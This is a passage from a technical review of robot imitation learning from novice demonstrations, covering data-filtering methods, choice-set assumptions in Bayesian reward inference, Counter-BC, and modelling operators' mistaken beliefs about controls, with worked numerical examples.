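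Influence functions use the robot's trials more directly. They estimate how a policy's performance would change if the laboratory removed one demonstration, without retraining the policy each time. Let $\theta$ be the policy's parameters, $\ell_i$ its training loss on demonstration $i$, and $J$ its performance. For small changes, removing demonstration $i$ from a set of $N$ changes performance by about

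$$\Delta J_i\approx \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla J(\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla \ell_i(\theta),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The gradient $\nabla \ell_i$ and the matrix show how the parameters would move without the demonstration, and $\nabla J$ shows whether that movement would help.

Suppose a policy has one parameter, its speed, and learns the mean of five recorded speeds: 2, 2, 2, 2 and 0. It moves at 1.6. With half the squared error as the loss, $H$ is 1 and the gradient for the zero is 1.6, so the formula predicts that removing the zero would raise the speed by 0.32, to 1.92. Removing it would actually raise the speed to 2.0. The zero is a harmful recording if the robot succeeds more often at higher speeds, but a helpful one if moving fast makes the robot spill the mug's contents.

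CUPID (2025) applies this idea to robot demonstrations and estimates $\nabla J$ from the policy's own successes and failures. The approach suits cases like the box-tucking task described earlier, where the robot learned a brittle strategy from demonstrations that looked better. It requires a set of robot trials, and it takes much more computation because a real policy has millions of parameters and $H$ has to be approximated.

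### Weighting operators and labelling actions

Instead of deleting recordings, a learner can estimate how far to trust each operator. Beliaev and colleagues proposed an early method of this kind in 2022, in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*. A simplified version assumes that operator $i$ follows a shared good policy $\pi^*$ with probability $\rho_i$ and otherwise picks one of $M$ possible actions at random:

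$$\pi_i(a\mid s)=\rho_i\,\pi^*(a\mid s)+\frac{1-\rho_i}{M}.$$

With four possible directions, someone with an expertise of 0.8 moves in the best direction 85% of the time, 80% through skill and 5% by chance, because a quarter of their random choices are right. The learner estimates the best policy $\pi^*$ and each person's expertise $\rho_i$ together, so it gives more weight to people whose choices agree with its current estimate of the policy.

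The method requires the dataset to record who gave each demonstration. Sojib and Begum object that it ignores how lay users' expertise changes over time. A fixed $\rho_i$ for each operator would average a novice's first attempts with her fiftieth. Treating each session as a separate operator would reduce the problem but leave fewer recordings for each estimate.

Quality labels, like those that Yan and colleagues used in pretraining, also let a learner keep all the data. In the simplest version, the label is 1 for successful attempts and 0 for failures, so a successful attempt that used an unreliable grasp still gets a 1. Chen and colleagues tested this version on the Square task with both demonstrations and robot trials. The policies succeeded 87.1% of the time, which was better than policies trained on the unfiltered demonstrations but seven percentage points below Demo-SCORE.

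In 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence took a finer approach by conditioning its policy on the quality of individual actions. The usual measure of an action's quality is its advantage, which is how much better things go after the action than they usually do from that state. Suppose operators with the gripper above the box typically need another 50 time steps to finish. If an operator spends ten steps reaching a state that typically takes 30 more, those steps have saved ten and count as good. If she spends them shaking the mug and still needs 50, she has lost ten. Moving the gripper away from the mug after a failed grasp can also count as good if it shortens the expected remaining time.

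### What each method requires

| Method | Labels | Robot trials | Operator's identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action variance | None | None | Only to compare operators |
| Range of path length, jerk and similar measures | None | None | Yes, to group each person's attempts |
| BED | None, but most recordings must be correct | None | No |
| DemInf | None, but all recordings must be successful | None | No |
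| Demo-SCORE | Success or failure of each robot trial; only successful demonstrations | About 80 to 125 in the smaller tests | No |
| Influence functions | Success or failure of each robot trial | Yes | No |
| Expertise estimation | None | None | Yes |
| Action-quality labels | Outcomes from which to estimate progress | Helpful, since demonstrations contain few failures | No |

A small laboratory can sensibly start by removing failed demonstrations, using the operators' own labels and a quick check, and then run one of the methods that needs no robot time. If the policy still fails in a recognizable way, the laboratory can use the policy's test trials to run Demo-SCORE. No experiment has compared all these methods on the same novices' recordings.

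### Habits that every operator shares

All of these methods rely on differences between recordings, so they can't detect a habit if the interface causes the same one in every operator.

Suppose four people use a spacemouse to move a mug into a box, and all of them want to do it quickly. Three find diagonals hard, so they start by moving straight up at 10 millimetres per step. The fourth has learned to combine the axes and starts diagonally, moving 7 millimetres across and 7 up per step. The average action is 1.75 millimetres across and 9.25 up. The squared difference from that average is 3.6 for each of the first three people and 32.6 for the fourth, so a consistency filter removes the fourth recording. The remaining set has an action variance of zero, the best possible score.

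Filtering makes goal inference worse because it deletes the direct path, the only recording that showed what all four people wanted. With the rewards from the first section, each high path multiplies the odds in favor of "clearance" over "speed" by $e^2$, and a direct path divides them by the same factor. The learner's odds for clearance are $e^4$, about 55 to 1, with all four recordings and $e^6$, about 400 to 1, after filtering.

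These methods' assumptions can lead them to rate a flaw highly if most demonstrations share it. Sojib and Begum treat the largest consistent group as the correct one. One possible sign of this problem is that their method, BED, missed 13 of the 30 deliberately wrong demonstrations in the task of placing a can in a bin. The expert had made those errors with smooth, efficient movements that resembled the correct demonstrations. Sakr and colleagues state that long paths can still score well if people repeat them reliably. They consider this a strength because a longer path may make the goal easier to read, but a detour that a device forces on everyone could score well for the same reason.

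Mutual information can even be higher for the detour than for a direct path. In a simple case with one starting position, a detour with equal numbers of steps up, across and down uses three actions, and the mug's position determines which comes next, so it scores $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6 bits. A direct diagonal path repeats a single action and scores zero. With many starting positions, the direct paths would vary too, so the difference should be smaller in real datasets.

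Robot trials reveal a shared habit only if it makes some trials fail. A high path over the box usually works, so Demo-SCORE has no basis for rejecting it. Advantage also misses the habit, because the expected remaining time already includes everybody's detour. If every recording contains the habit, no score can select a subset without it.

A team that wants to infer goals therefore needs some recordings without the habit, for example a few made by the same people through a different interface. It should score each interface's recordings separately. If it pools 80 spacemouse recordings with 20 hand-guided ones, a consistency filter may well treat the hand-guided ones as the errors.

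### Valid strategies that few people use

Filters can also remove good demonstrations just because they are rare. Suppose 95 people pass a bottle on the left and five pass it on the right, all safely. Elsewhere in the dataset, left and right moves are equally common. At the bottle, a pass on the left contributes $\log_2(0.95/0.5)$, about 0.9 bits, to the mutual information, while a pass on the right contributes $\log_2(0.05/0.5)$, about −3.3 bits. The five recordings therefore get low scores at that point. If the filter removes them, the policy never learns what to do when something blocks the left side.

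Trial-based filtering has a related problem. A policy trained on only five passes on the right may fail at them because it had too few examples, and Demo-SCORE can't distinguish that from an unreliable strategy. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method may reduce the range of states the policy can handle. They accept this because they want the best final performance on one task, and they recommend the method for the last stage of training, not for pretraining, where wide coverage helps. In their experiments on the Square task, the method removed between 16% and 67% of the demonstrations, depending on the mixture.

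Sakr and colleagues reply that consistency and useful variety are compatible if operators demonstrate from many starting positions and perform each demonstration steadily. This preserves variety in the task but not in the method, so an operator who always passes on the right still looks unusual next to everyone else. Hejna and colleagues say that their score does not explicitly reward diversity in starting states either, so the collection protocol has to provide it.

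A laboratory can reduce the harm from filtering by watching the lowest-scoring recordings before it removes them from the training set. If several show the same successful strategy, it can collect more examples of that strategy, or train with and without those recordings. It should also compare training on the filtered set with training on a random subset of the same size, to check that the score chooses recordings better than chance. A comparison with the full set should check whether filtering was worth the lost data. The laboratory should keep the removed recordings in storage, since a later learning algorithm may be able to use them.

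## Inferring the goal when the interface limits what can be shown

A filter can't remove a detour that the interface forces on every operator, but goal inference can account for it if the learner has accurate information about what else the operator could have done. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, a demonstration is informative only in comparison with the operator's other options, called the choice set. If the learner's version of this set includes movements that the operator's device or skill ruled out, the learner wrongly treats the absence of those movements as evidence of what the operator wants.

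For some kinds of feedback, the choice set is obvious. In Jeon and colleagues' framework, a person who can only reward or punish a robot has two options, +1 and −1. But nobody can list everything a novice could have made a robot arm do, so the learner has to estimate that choice set.

### The best run still spills the coffee

Jonnavittula and Losey's *I Know What You Meant* describes someone using a joystick to teach an assistive robot arm to carry a cup of coffee. She wants the cup to stay upright, but she can't coordinate the arm well enough, and even her best run spills 75% of the coffee. The robot has to decide between two rewards, one for keeping the cup upright and one for spilling.

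Let $\Xi_{\mathcal R}$ be the learner's estimate of her choice set, and $\mathcal D$ the $N$ demonstrations she has given. The learner's belief in a reward $r$ is then

$$b(r) \propto \frac{\exp\big(\beta \sum_{\xi\in\mathcal D} r(\xi)\big)}{\big(\sum_{\xi'\in\Xi_{\mathcal R}} \exp(\beta\, r(\xi'))\big)^N}\, P(r),$$

where $P(r)$ is the prior. The numerator is large if the demonstrations score well on that reward. The denominator is large if the estimated set contains alternatives that score well, so a reward loses probability when the operator seems to have ignored better ways of earning it.

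The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from the paper. Suppose $\beta$ is 5 and both rewards start out equally likely. The "upright" reward is the share of coffee left in the cup, and the "spill" reward is the share spilled. If the learner assumes that she could have spilled 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, someone who wants the cup upright would spill 75% with probability 1.7%, while someone who wants to spill would do so with probability 20.5%. After seeing 75% spilled, the learner therefore gives "upright" a probability of $1.7/(1.7+20.5)$, about 8%.

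| Spills in the learner's choice set | Chance of a 75% spill if she wants "upright" | Chance of a 75% spill if she wants "spill" | Probability of "upright" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 25, 50, 75, 100% | 1.7% | 20.5% | 8% |
| 75, 100% | 77.7% | 22.3% | 78% |
| 75% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The recording is the same in every row. With the first set, more recordings make the error worse, since three identical runs give odds of about 1,800 to 1 in favor of "spill". With the second set, which is what she could really do, the same three runs give odds of 43 to 1 in favor of "upright".

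### Overestimating and underestimating the operator

A learner will rarely know exactly which demonstrations the operator could have given, so Jonnavittula and Losey ask whether it is safer to overestimate or underestimate that range. They prove that overestimating it tends to make the learner overconfident and, at worst, certain of the wrong reward. Underestimating it makes the learner too cautious, and at worst it learns nothing.

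The proofs assume that the operator always chooses the best demonstration in her set ($\beta$ is infinite), that the learner's set includes what she showed, that no two movements earn the same reward, and that one of the two sets contains the other. Under these conditions, a demonstration has a probability of 1 for a given reward if it is the best option in the learner's set, and 0 otherwise. Adding options to the learner's set can only change a probability from 1 to 0. This can rule out the true reward, as when the learner adds a run without spills to the coffee operator's set. Removing options can only do the reverse. If only the demonstration remains, every reward explains it equally well and the learner keeps its prior, as in the table's last row.

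The worst cases follow from this argument, but the claim about overconfidence needs one more condition. Jonnavittula and Losey measure confidence by entropy, and ruling out a reward lowers entropy only if the prior is fairly even. If one reward starts at 98% and two others at 1% each, ruling out the first leaves the others at 50% each, so confidence is lower than before.

In the earlier *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) instead suggest erring towards a large choice set. They simulated people demonstrating routes across grids containing lava, and drew the person's choice set and the learner's at random. The learner tended to be overconfident when its set was too small and underconfident when it was too large, which is the reverse of the proof's result. Their learner used a finite $\beta$, so extra options changed the probabilities gradually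 instead of ruling rewards out.

That suggestion is not very convincing for operators limited by an interface. Freedman and colleagues measured regret, the reward lost by comparison with a learner that knows the true set of routes the person could show. When the person could show the best route, the average regret was −0.04 if the learner's set was too large and 0.04 if it was too small. With a standard deviation of 0.49 over 24 cases, these two averages are indistinguishable. But when the learner's set included the best route and the person could not show it, as with the coffee operator, a set that was too large had an average regret of 0.23.

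The worst results came when the learner's set included the best route, which the person couldn't take, and left out some routes the person could take. Regret then averaged 2.06 and reached as high as 24.7. In one example, the person had two bad routes and picked the one with slightly less lava. All the other routes in the learner's set were shorter and crossed less lava, so the learner inferred that the person wanted a long route through lava. A practical method can make this kind of error if it generates alternatives that the operator couldn't have produced and leaves out some that she could.

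### Generating simpler alternatives

A learner that waits for the operator to reveal her choice set may not see all of it, because she is trying to give good demonstrations and rarely shows bad ones. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if she can either tilt the cup or turn it over completely, and $\beta$ is 5, the learner has at most a 29% chance of seeing it turned over even once in 50 demonstrations.

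Their method instead starts with the demonstrations and adds altered versions of each one. It makes three kinds of alteration:

- *Noise.* The software bends the recorded path slightly, as if the operator had pushed the joystick a little wrong.
- *Fewer inputs.* It looks for a sequence of commands $U$ that nearly reproduces the path with less input. If $g(U)$ is the path that the commands produce, it minimizes $\lVert\xi-g(U)\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert U\rVert_1^2$, where $\lambda$ sets how strongly it favors small and sparse commands.
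- *Steadier inputs.* It replaces the second term with $\lambda\sum_t\lVert u^t-u^{t-1}\rVert^2$, which penalizes changes from one command to the next.

In the coffee task, moving the arm sideways also tilts the cup, so the operator keeps correcting the tilt. Versions of her demonstration with fewer or steadier commands leave out some of these corrections and spill more. Her demonstration keeps the cup more upright than these alternatives do, so the learner infers that she wants it upright, although she never showed a level cup.

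### Simulations and a user study

Jonnavittula and Losey compared this method with standard Bayesian goal inference, which assumes that the operator could have shown any movement, and with a method that generated alternatives only by adding noise. Their simulations also included an ideal learner that knew the true choice set.

The simulated operators did four tasks, each with a built-in limit. They steered around lava with a short range of vision, balanced a pole or landed a spacecraft when they could change their commands only occasionally, or guided three cars through an obstacle course while controlling one at a time. Across different values of $\beta$, standard inference was more confident than the ideal learner, while the two methods that underestimated the operator were less confident than it. The full method recovered the intended reward from poor demonstrations.

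In the user study, ten students drove a seven-jointed arm with a two-axis joystick and gave three to five demonstrations of each of three tasks. In one, the arm had to rotate around an obstacle to drop trash in a bin, but the joystick controlled only the gripper's position. In another, students stacked a marker while software added random movement to the arm. The third was the coffee task. All three methods learned from the same demonstrations.

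Standard inference reproduced the students' flawed movements. The full method estimated the reward weights with less error than the other two, and its movements had less regret. Noise alone wasn't enough, which suggests that much of the improvement came from the simpler alternatives. Students also gave the full method higher ratings when asked, for example, whether the robot had learned their objective and whether they would use the method again ($p<0.01$).

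A test with ten students is enough to show that the method can work on a real robot arm, but the study design favored the method because the researchers chose the goals and imposed the limits, so every odd feature of a demonstration really was unintended. Settings such as $\lambda$ also need tuning and may depend on the task.

### Detours

The method works only if simpler commands would produce a result the operator considers worse. This is true of the coffee example, but not of the spacemouse operator's high path over the box in the first section. Penalizing large commands shortens each movement, so one of the generated alternatives will be a slightly lower path. Because her path is higher than that alternative, the learner wrongly infers that she wants the extra clearance.

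Suppose the high path scores 0 for speed and 2 for clearance, as before, and the generated path scores 0.5 and 1.5. With $\beta$ at 1, the learner assigns "clearance" a probability of 62%. It would assign 88% if it treated the direct path as available to her, and 50% if it correctly treated the high path as her only option, so these equations reduce the error but do not remove it.

*When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) handles detours by leaving the operator's commands out of the reward. The learner estimates how close each situation is to the end of the task. If a demonstration lasts $T$ steps, the situation at step $t$ gets the value $\delta^{T-t}$, where $\delta$ is a number below 1. The robot then practises by trial and error and earns a reward whenever this value rises. It can use commands that the operator's joystick could not send.

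A shortcut passes through situations that no demonstration contains, so the software must estimate their values. It finds stretches of the robot's own attempts that begin and end in situations whose values it can predict reliably, and interpolates between them. With $\delta$ at 0.9, a situation 20 steps from the goal has a value of 0.12, and one 10 steps away has a value of 0.35. If the robot finds a shortcut between them, the situation halfway along gets a value of 0.21, and the rising values encourage the robot to continue.

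In a test with a real arm, an operator used a joystick that moved one axis at a time to demonstrate picking up and placing an object. A behavioural-cloning policy copied the segmented movement and took 100 seconds, while the new method's policy, trained in simulation, took 12. The new method would probably find the direct path for the mug.

Li, Jain and colleagues' method would not help the coffee operator, because they assume a competent operator who reaches the right end state by an inefficient route. Her recordings end with a nearly empty cup, so the robot would learn to reach that wrong end state sooner.

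### Carrying the idea over to copying

Behavioural cloning has no reward to infer, but a similar correction is possible. Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, assume that each recorded action is the intended action plus an error. Their method, Counter-BC, lets the policy choose any action within a distance $\Delta$ of the recorded one:

$$\mathcal C(s,a)=\{a' : \lVert a-a'\rVert\le\Delta\}.$$

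Training then minimizes

$$-\sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal D}\ \sum_{a'\in\mathcal C(s,a)}\hat\pi(a'\mid s)\,\log\pi(a'\mid s),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\hat\pi$ is the same policy rescaled so that its probabilities within the set add up to 1. The loss is low when the policy is confident about one action and that action lies inside the set. If $\Delta$ is zero, the method is ordinary cloning.

Suppose three people in nearly the same situation push the gripper sideways at speeds of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.7. Ordinary cloning with a normal distribution learns a mean of 0.43 and a standard deviation of 0.25. With $\Delta$ at 0.4, any speed from 0.3 to 0.5 is within $\Delta$ of all three, so Counter-BC can learn to use one of these speeds every time. Because a neural network tends to give similar outputs in similar situations, the method also favors policies that change smoothly.

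After up to five minutes of practice, twenty students demonstrated three simulated tasks: crossing an intersection, balancing a pole on a cart, and racing a car using images. Sagheb and Losey pooled the students' data and added tests with artificial errors. They also used robomimic's mixed-skill recordings of placing a can in a bin. The table gives Counter-BC's relative improvement over four other methods.

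| Compared with | Intersection | Pole on a cart | Car racing | Can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 10% | 39% | 2,370% | 21% |
| Cloning weighted by estimated expertise | 144% | 129% | 1,179% | 13% |
| Cloning with memory | 8% | 51% | 276% | 15% |
| Cloning that favors common actions | 9% | 38% | 563% | 11% |

The car-racing percentages are so large because the other methods barely moved the car. The can task is the closest to what novices usually teach robot arms to do, and the improvement there was 11% to 21%. The expertise method was at a disadvantage because it had no labels showing who gave each demonstration.

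The same students then used a joystick to play air hockey with a real arm for two minutes each. The researchers pooled the data and trained policies on samples of five sizes, from 10 to 160 seconds, with ten training runs per size. Counter-BC hit the puck more often than plain cloning, expertise weighting and the method that favors common actions ($p<0.001$ for each), and took less time per hit. Counter-BC and expertise weighting moved the paddle about the same distance per hit, but the expertise-weighting policy mostly stayed near its starting position and missed the puck.

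Some of this advantage may come from less random movement. The policies sample their actions from a distribution, so a cloned policy reproduces some of the random variation in the students' demonstrations. Training with Counter-BC removes this variation. Using the cloned policy's average action might do as well, and is worth testing, especially because Counter-BC takes about five times as long to train.

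The method works better for small errors around the right action than for limits imposed by a device. Sagheb and Losey recommend scaling actions to a maximum length of 1 and setting $\Delta$ between 0.2 and 0.5. On that scale, a full-speed command to move straight up is 0.77 away from a full-speed diagonal command. This is more than the recommended distance, so a policy trained on spacemouse detours could not replace the upward movement with the diagonal one without exceeding it.

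### When a skilled operator meant it

All these methods can remove something the operator wanted. For example, a skilled operator might deliberately pour out three-quarters of the coffee and keep the rest. To model this, we can compare "upright" with a "leave a quarter" reward, which equals 1 minus the absolute difference between the share spilled and 0.75, again with equal priors and $\beta$ at 5.

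If the learner assumes the expert could have chosen any of the five possible spills, it gives "leave a quarter" a probability of 97% after one recording. If it assumes she could only have spilled 75 or 100%, both rewards explain her choice equally well. The probability is then 50% however many times she repeats the demonstration, so the assumption that helped the learner infer the novice's goal prevents it from inferring the expert's.

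Underestimating the demonstrator still leaves the learner unsure, so it could ask her, if it reports its confidence. Li, Jain and colleagues' method lacks this safeguard. In one of their simulations, the demonstrator follows two edges of a grid and the robot learns to cut diagonally across. The diagonal is an improvement if the demonstrator could only move horizontally and vertically, as in the simulation, but not if she was avoiding a wet floor in the middle.

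Counter-BC can lose smaller details. If most people approach a cup at full speed (1.0) and one careful operator slows to 0.6, their actions differ by 0.4, so a policy trained with a radius of 0.4 can fail to learn her slower approach. Sagheb and Losey advise a smaller radius for experts, but that requires knowing who the experts are. They also expect the policy to learn only one goal when operators have different goals.

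Recordings alone generally can't show whether the person wanted a feature of the demonstration or the interface imposed it. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reviews proofs that the same behaviour usually fits many combinations of a goal and a way of pursuing it. The paper proposes collecting behaviour in tasks where the reward is known and training a network to predict rewards from behaviour. In simulated robot tasks, the network inferred rewards even from very poor demonstrations. The method requires people to behave the same way in training and in later use.

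A small laboratory could use a simpler version of this idea, though none of these studies tested it. Before the real task, it would ask each operator to carry a cup as level as she can. Suppose she then spills 75% of the contents in her demonstration. If she also spilled 75% in the test, the spill is weak evidence of what she wanted. If she spilled only 5% in the test, she probably meant to pour. An operator who can make the movement but misjudges what the controls will do needs a different correction, which the next section covers.

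### How practice changes the choice set

An operator's choice set also grows as she learns, so the result of such a test goes out of date. Two small experiments illustrate how this differs from the robot's own limits, which don't change with practice.

*A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026) compared how nine surgeons and residents and seven novices moved an eye surgery instrument by hand and by teleoperation. Over four teleoperated trials, completion time fell by 27 seconds per trial and the number of movement segments by 14 per trial, and neither had levelled off. The gap between the two methods showed no detectable change on measures that depend on the robot's speed limit and joint range. According to the paper, this doesn't prove the gap was constant.

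*Hands-free Telelocomotion of a Wheeled Humanoid toward Dynamic Mobile Manipulation via Teleoperation* (2022) reports a similar pattern in preliminary tests of steering a robot by leaning. Between the first and third days, the average time on a course marked with cones fell from 12.65 to 11.41 seconds. Times on a straight line didn't change significantly, probably because the robot was already near its top speed. With more sensitive controls, the cone-course time fell further, to 8.79 seconds, so adjusting the interface, like practice, can widen the range of demonstrations a person can choose from.

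Practice can also add new kinds of movement. Mandlekar and colleagues' remote operators turned their phones more as they gained experience, so a learning algorithm shouldn't treat a lack of rotation in their early recordings as a preference. In *Body-Machine Interfaces after Spinal Cord Injury*, people who controlled a computer with body movements made much straighter and smoother reaches after 12 sessions, and a measure of jerk fell by 93%. People also differ in initial ability. In *Age-dependent differences in learning to control a robot arm* (Ranganathan, Lee and colleagues, 2019), adults and children steered an arm with their shoulders and torso, and most of the nine-year-olds couldn't complete the task.

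Pooling sessions weakens the inference. Suppose the coffee operator can only spill 75% or 100% in her first session, and she spills 75% in each of three runs. In a later session she can also manage a 25% spill, and she records one. If a learner uses the set of spills that were possible in each session, the odds in favor of "upright" are more than 2,000 to 1. If it uses the later set for all four runs, the odds are only 2 to 1, because that set includes a 25% spill she couldn't have managed in the first session. Jonnavittula and Losey's algorithm could have this problem if it received both sessions together, since it puts all of a person's demonstrations into one set.

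A laboratory that labels its recordings by session can avoid this by estimating a separate choice set for each session. It would need to repeat the level-cup test every session, and perhaps again at the end of a long first session, when a novice is improving fastest. Device limits, such as a joystick that controls only position, need recording only when someone changes the device or its settings.

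## Inferring the goal when the operator misjudges the controls

The coffee operator could not have kept the cup level even if she had understood the joystick perfectly. Other newcomers have controls that allow the right movement but don't know which input produces it. They choose inputs that would work if the robot responded as they expect, which it doesn't. A learning algorithm that assumes they know how the robot responds can infer the opposite of what they want.

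### Three presses to the left

Suppose there is one cup to the left of the gripper and another to the right, and the controls are mirrored, so pressing left moves the gripper right. An operator who wants the left cup presses left three times in quick succession, which moves the gripper away from it. At each press, she has a 0.73 probability of choosing the direction she believes leads to her cup. The Boltzmann-rational model gives this probability if $\beta$ is 1 and the better direction is worth one more unit of reward than the other.

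The learner doesn't know which cup she wants, and it may not know what she expects the buttons to do. That leaves four possibilities.

| Cup she wants | Controls she expects | Probability of three left presses |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Ordinary | 39% |
| Left | Mirrored | 2% |
| Right | Ordinary | 2% |
| Right | Mirrored | 39% |

If the learner assumes she knows that the controls are mirrored, it gives the right cup a probability of 95%. If it assumes she is equally likely to expect ordinary or mirrored controls, each cup stays at 50%. In that case, the presses raise to 95% the probability that she either wants the left cup and expects ordinary controls, or wants the right cup and expects mirrored ones. These two explanations predict exactly the same presses, so a hundred more would not distinguish them.

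To separate the goal from the belief, the laboratory can tell her which cup to reach for. Each time she presses left when asked for the left cup, the odds that she expects ordinary controls rise by a factor of 2.7. Starting from even odds, two such presses bring the probability to 88%, and three bring it to 95%. Suppose practice with known goals has raised it to 90%. If she then presses left three times while reaching for a cup of her own choice, the learner assigns the left cup a probability of 86%. Further left presses can raise this to at most 90%, because in this example the probability assigned to her goal can't exceed the probability assigned to her belief.

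Treating her presses as less reliable doesn't solve the problem. If the learner assumes that she knows the mapping but picks the better direction only 60% of the time, it still assigns a 77% probability to the right-hand cup. Schwarzer and colleagues describe a proof by Skalse and Abate that, even with unlimited data, a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality is only sure to find the best behaviour if the person takes the best action more often than any other. This operator doesn't meet that condition, because with mirrored controls she most often takes the worst action.

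Economists who infer preferences from people's choices over time also find that several reward functions fit the same behaviour, as Rawat and Rust (2026) note in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

### Fitting beliefs on known tasks

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, turned practice with known goals into an algorithm. It estimates the operator's internal dynamics model, or what she expects each input to do. Let $T(s'\mid s,a)$ be the probability she assigns to reaching situation $s'$ if she takes action $a$ in situation $s$. The value she sees in that action is

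$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big],\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_{a}\exp Q(s,a),$$

where $R$ is the reward and $\gamma$ is a number that reduces the weight of later rewards. She then takes each action with probability proportional to $\exp Q(s,a)$. Standard goal inference uses the real robot's dynamics for $T$. Reddy and colleagues first have people do tasks with known rewards, and search for the $T$ that makes their recorded actions most probable. They then keep that $T$ fixed and use it to infer what the person wants in a new task.

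A single known task is not enough to identify what the operator believes the controls do. If she only ever reaches for the left cup, her actions also fit a belief that any button will take the gripper there. Known tasks with different goals help rule out such beliefs. Reddy and colleagues also tried considering only beliefs that mix up real commands, so that the person presses one button and expects the effect of another, as with mirrored controls. This helped when the simulated user confused the buttons in the same way everywhere, but had mixed effects when the confusion varied by location.

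The researchers tested the algorithm on simulated users whose mistaken beliefs were known, so they could check its estimates. One user moved around a grid of 49 squares with the wrong idea of what the four buttons did. The algorithm learned what the user expected each button to do, and it became more accurate as the number of known tasks grew. Another user steered a point toward a target with keys that accelerated the point, but acted as if each key set its speed directly. Because the point kept moving after it was accelerated, it swung back and forth around the target or left the area. The algorithm correctly inferred that the user believed the point had no inertia.

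The simulation closest to learning from a novice's demonstrations used the grid again, but with unknown rewards. Standard inference, which assumed that the user knew what the buttons did, failed to recover the rewards. The same method recovered them accurately when it used the user's beliefs about the buttons, learned from tasks with known rewards. Estimating rewards and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first, as the example of the two cups would suggest.

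### The Lunar Lander study

The grid simulations used 1,000 demonstrations per known task, far more than a novice could record. Reddy and colleagues also ran a study with 12 people using the game Lunar Lander, in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags could be in nine places, each of which was a known task. After 9 to 18 practice rounds, each person played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without, in an order that varied between people.

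The researchers could simulate the game's physics but had no ready equations to fit, so they used 100 randomly chosen versions of the physics as the beliefs a player might hold. Game speed mattered most, and players' actions fitted a slower game than the real one. Players seemed to underestimate how strongly gravity would pull the lander.

For each input, the assistance inferred where the player expected the lander to go next and sent the command that would bring the real lander closest to that position. In the example with the cups, it would turn a left press into the command that moves the gripper left. Players landed successfully more often and crashed less often with the assistance ($p<0.0001$ for both). Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

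This shows that the fitted model was useful, but not necessarily that it described what people believed. The assisted lander moved 30% more slowly on average, which could make the game easier for anyone. A player who understood the physics perfectly but reacted slowly might also look like someone who expected a slower game. Reddy and colleagues also suggest that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because planning is hard.

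Which explanation is right may not matter for goal inference, as long as the fitted model predicts how the person will act in a new task. But the study did not test whether the model could recover a person's unknown reward function. It used the model only to estimate where each player wanted the lander to be a moment later.

Pooling data from several people may reduce the number of known-goal trials each new operator needs. The researchers based each participant's assistance on a model fitted to earlier participants' unassisted play, and a model later fitted to that participant's own play matched it. If newcomers to a robot arm also share a misjudgment, a laboratory could use earlier operators' known-goal trials to make a first estimate for the next operator. But a study of twelve people playing one game can't show that arm operators share one, so each new operator would still need a few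 trials of her own.

### Intended and measured inputs

An operator who knows the controls can still give the wrong input by accident. This happens often with a sip-and-puff device, which people with severe motor impairments use to steer a wheelchair or robot by breathing through a straw. Suppose a soft puff moves the robot forward and a hard puff switches to a mode for moving in another direction. If the operator puffs harder than she intended, the robot changes mode instead of moving.

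Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020), in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, separate the input that a person intends, $i$, from the input that the device measures, $m$. If $a$ is the action she wants from the robot, then

$$P(a\mid m)\propto P(a)\sum_{i}P(m\mid i)\,P(i\mid a).$$

Here $P(a)$ is the probability that she wants action $a$ at this point in the task, $P(i\mid a)$ represents her knowledge of the controls, and $P(m\mid i)$ represents slips between her intention and the measurement.

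Suppose she chooses the correct kind of puff 90% of the time, and the device registers 20% of her intended soft puffs as hard and 10% of her intended hard puffs as soft. The device will measure a hard puff with probability $0.9\times0.2+0.1\times0.9=0.27$ if she wants to move forward, and $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.2=0.83$ if she wants to switch modes. If moving forward is nine times as likely as switching at this point in the task, and the device measures a hard puff, there is still a 75% chance that she wanted to move forward.

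Gopinath and colleagues used two short tests to estimate each person's knowledge of the controls and their slips in using them. In one, the person saw a picture of a robot action and chose the input they thought would produce it. In the other, the screen showed an instruction such as "Soft Puff", and the software recorded what the device measured when the person tried to follow it.

Ten people then steered a simulated robot along set paths in 360 trials, controlling one of three dimensions at a time. When the software rated an input as very likely unintended, it either blocked the input or replaced it with the one it inferred the person had intended. Replacing inputs gave the shortest times, raised the success rate and lowered the workload. Trials took longer with blocking than with no assistance, because people had to work out the right input themselves.

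The software had the route, so it could calculate which action made sense at each point. The participants had trained until they knew the controls reasonably well. The study therefore shows that software can correct slips when it already has the goal. A program that infers the goal would have to estimate $P(a)$ from the goal it was trying to infer.

The two tests may be more useful to a laboratory that records demonstrations, because they show whether an operator who gives wrong inputs has misunderstood the controls or is making random slips. A lower $\beta$ can partly allow for slips, but not for a misunderstanding. In Gopinath and colleagues' simulations, correcting slips also helped less when the simulated user's knowledge of the controls was poor.

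### Beliefs that go out of date

Reddy and colleagues assume that a person's beliefs stay the same. They consider this reasonable for someone who has had some practice but still finds the robot unintuitive. The assumption may not hold for a novice in her first minutes, because she can learn from every movement of the robot.

If a learner estimates what the operator believes about the controls and never updates that estimate, it can later infer her goal less accurately than a learner that makes no such correction. Suppose the controls are mirrored, and the learner decides from early trials that there is a 90% chance the operator expects ordinary controls. By the next session, she has learned that they are mirrored. She wants the cup on the left, so she presses right three times and the gripper moves left. The learner still uses its old estimate to interpret her presses, so it assigns an 86%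 probability to the cup on the right. A learner without the correction would have assigned 95% to the cup on the left.

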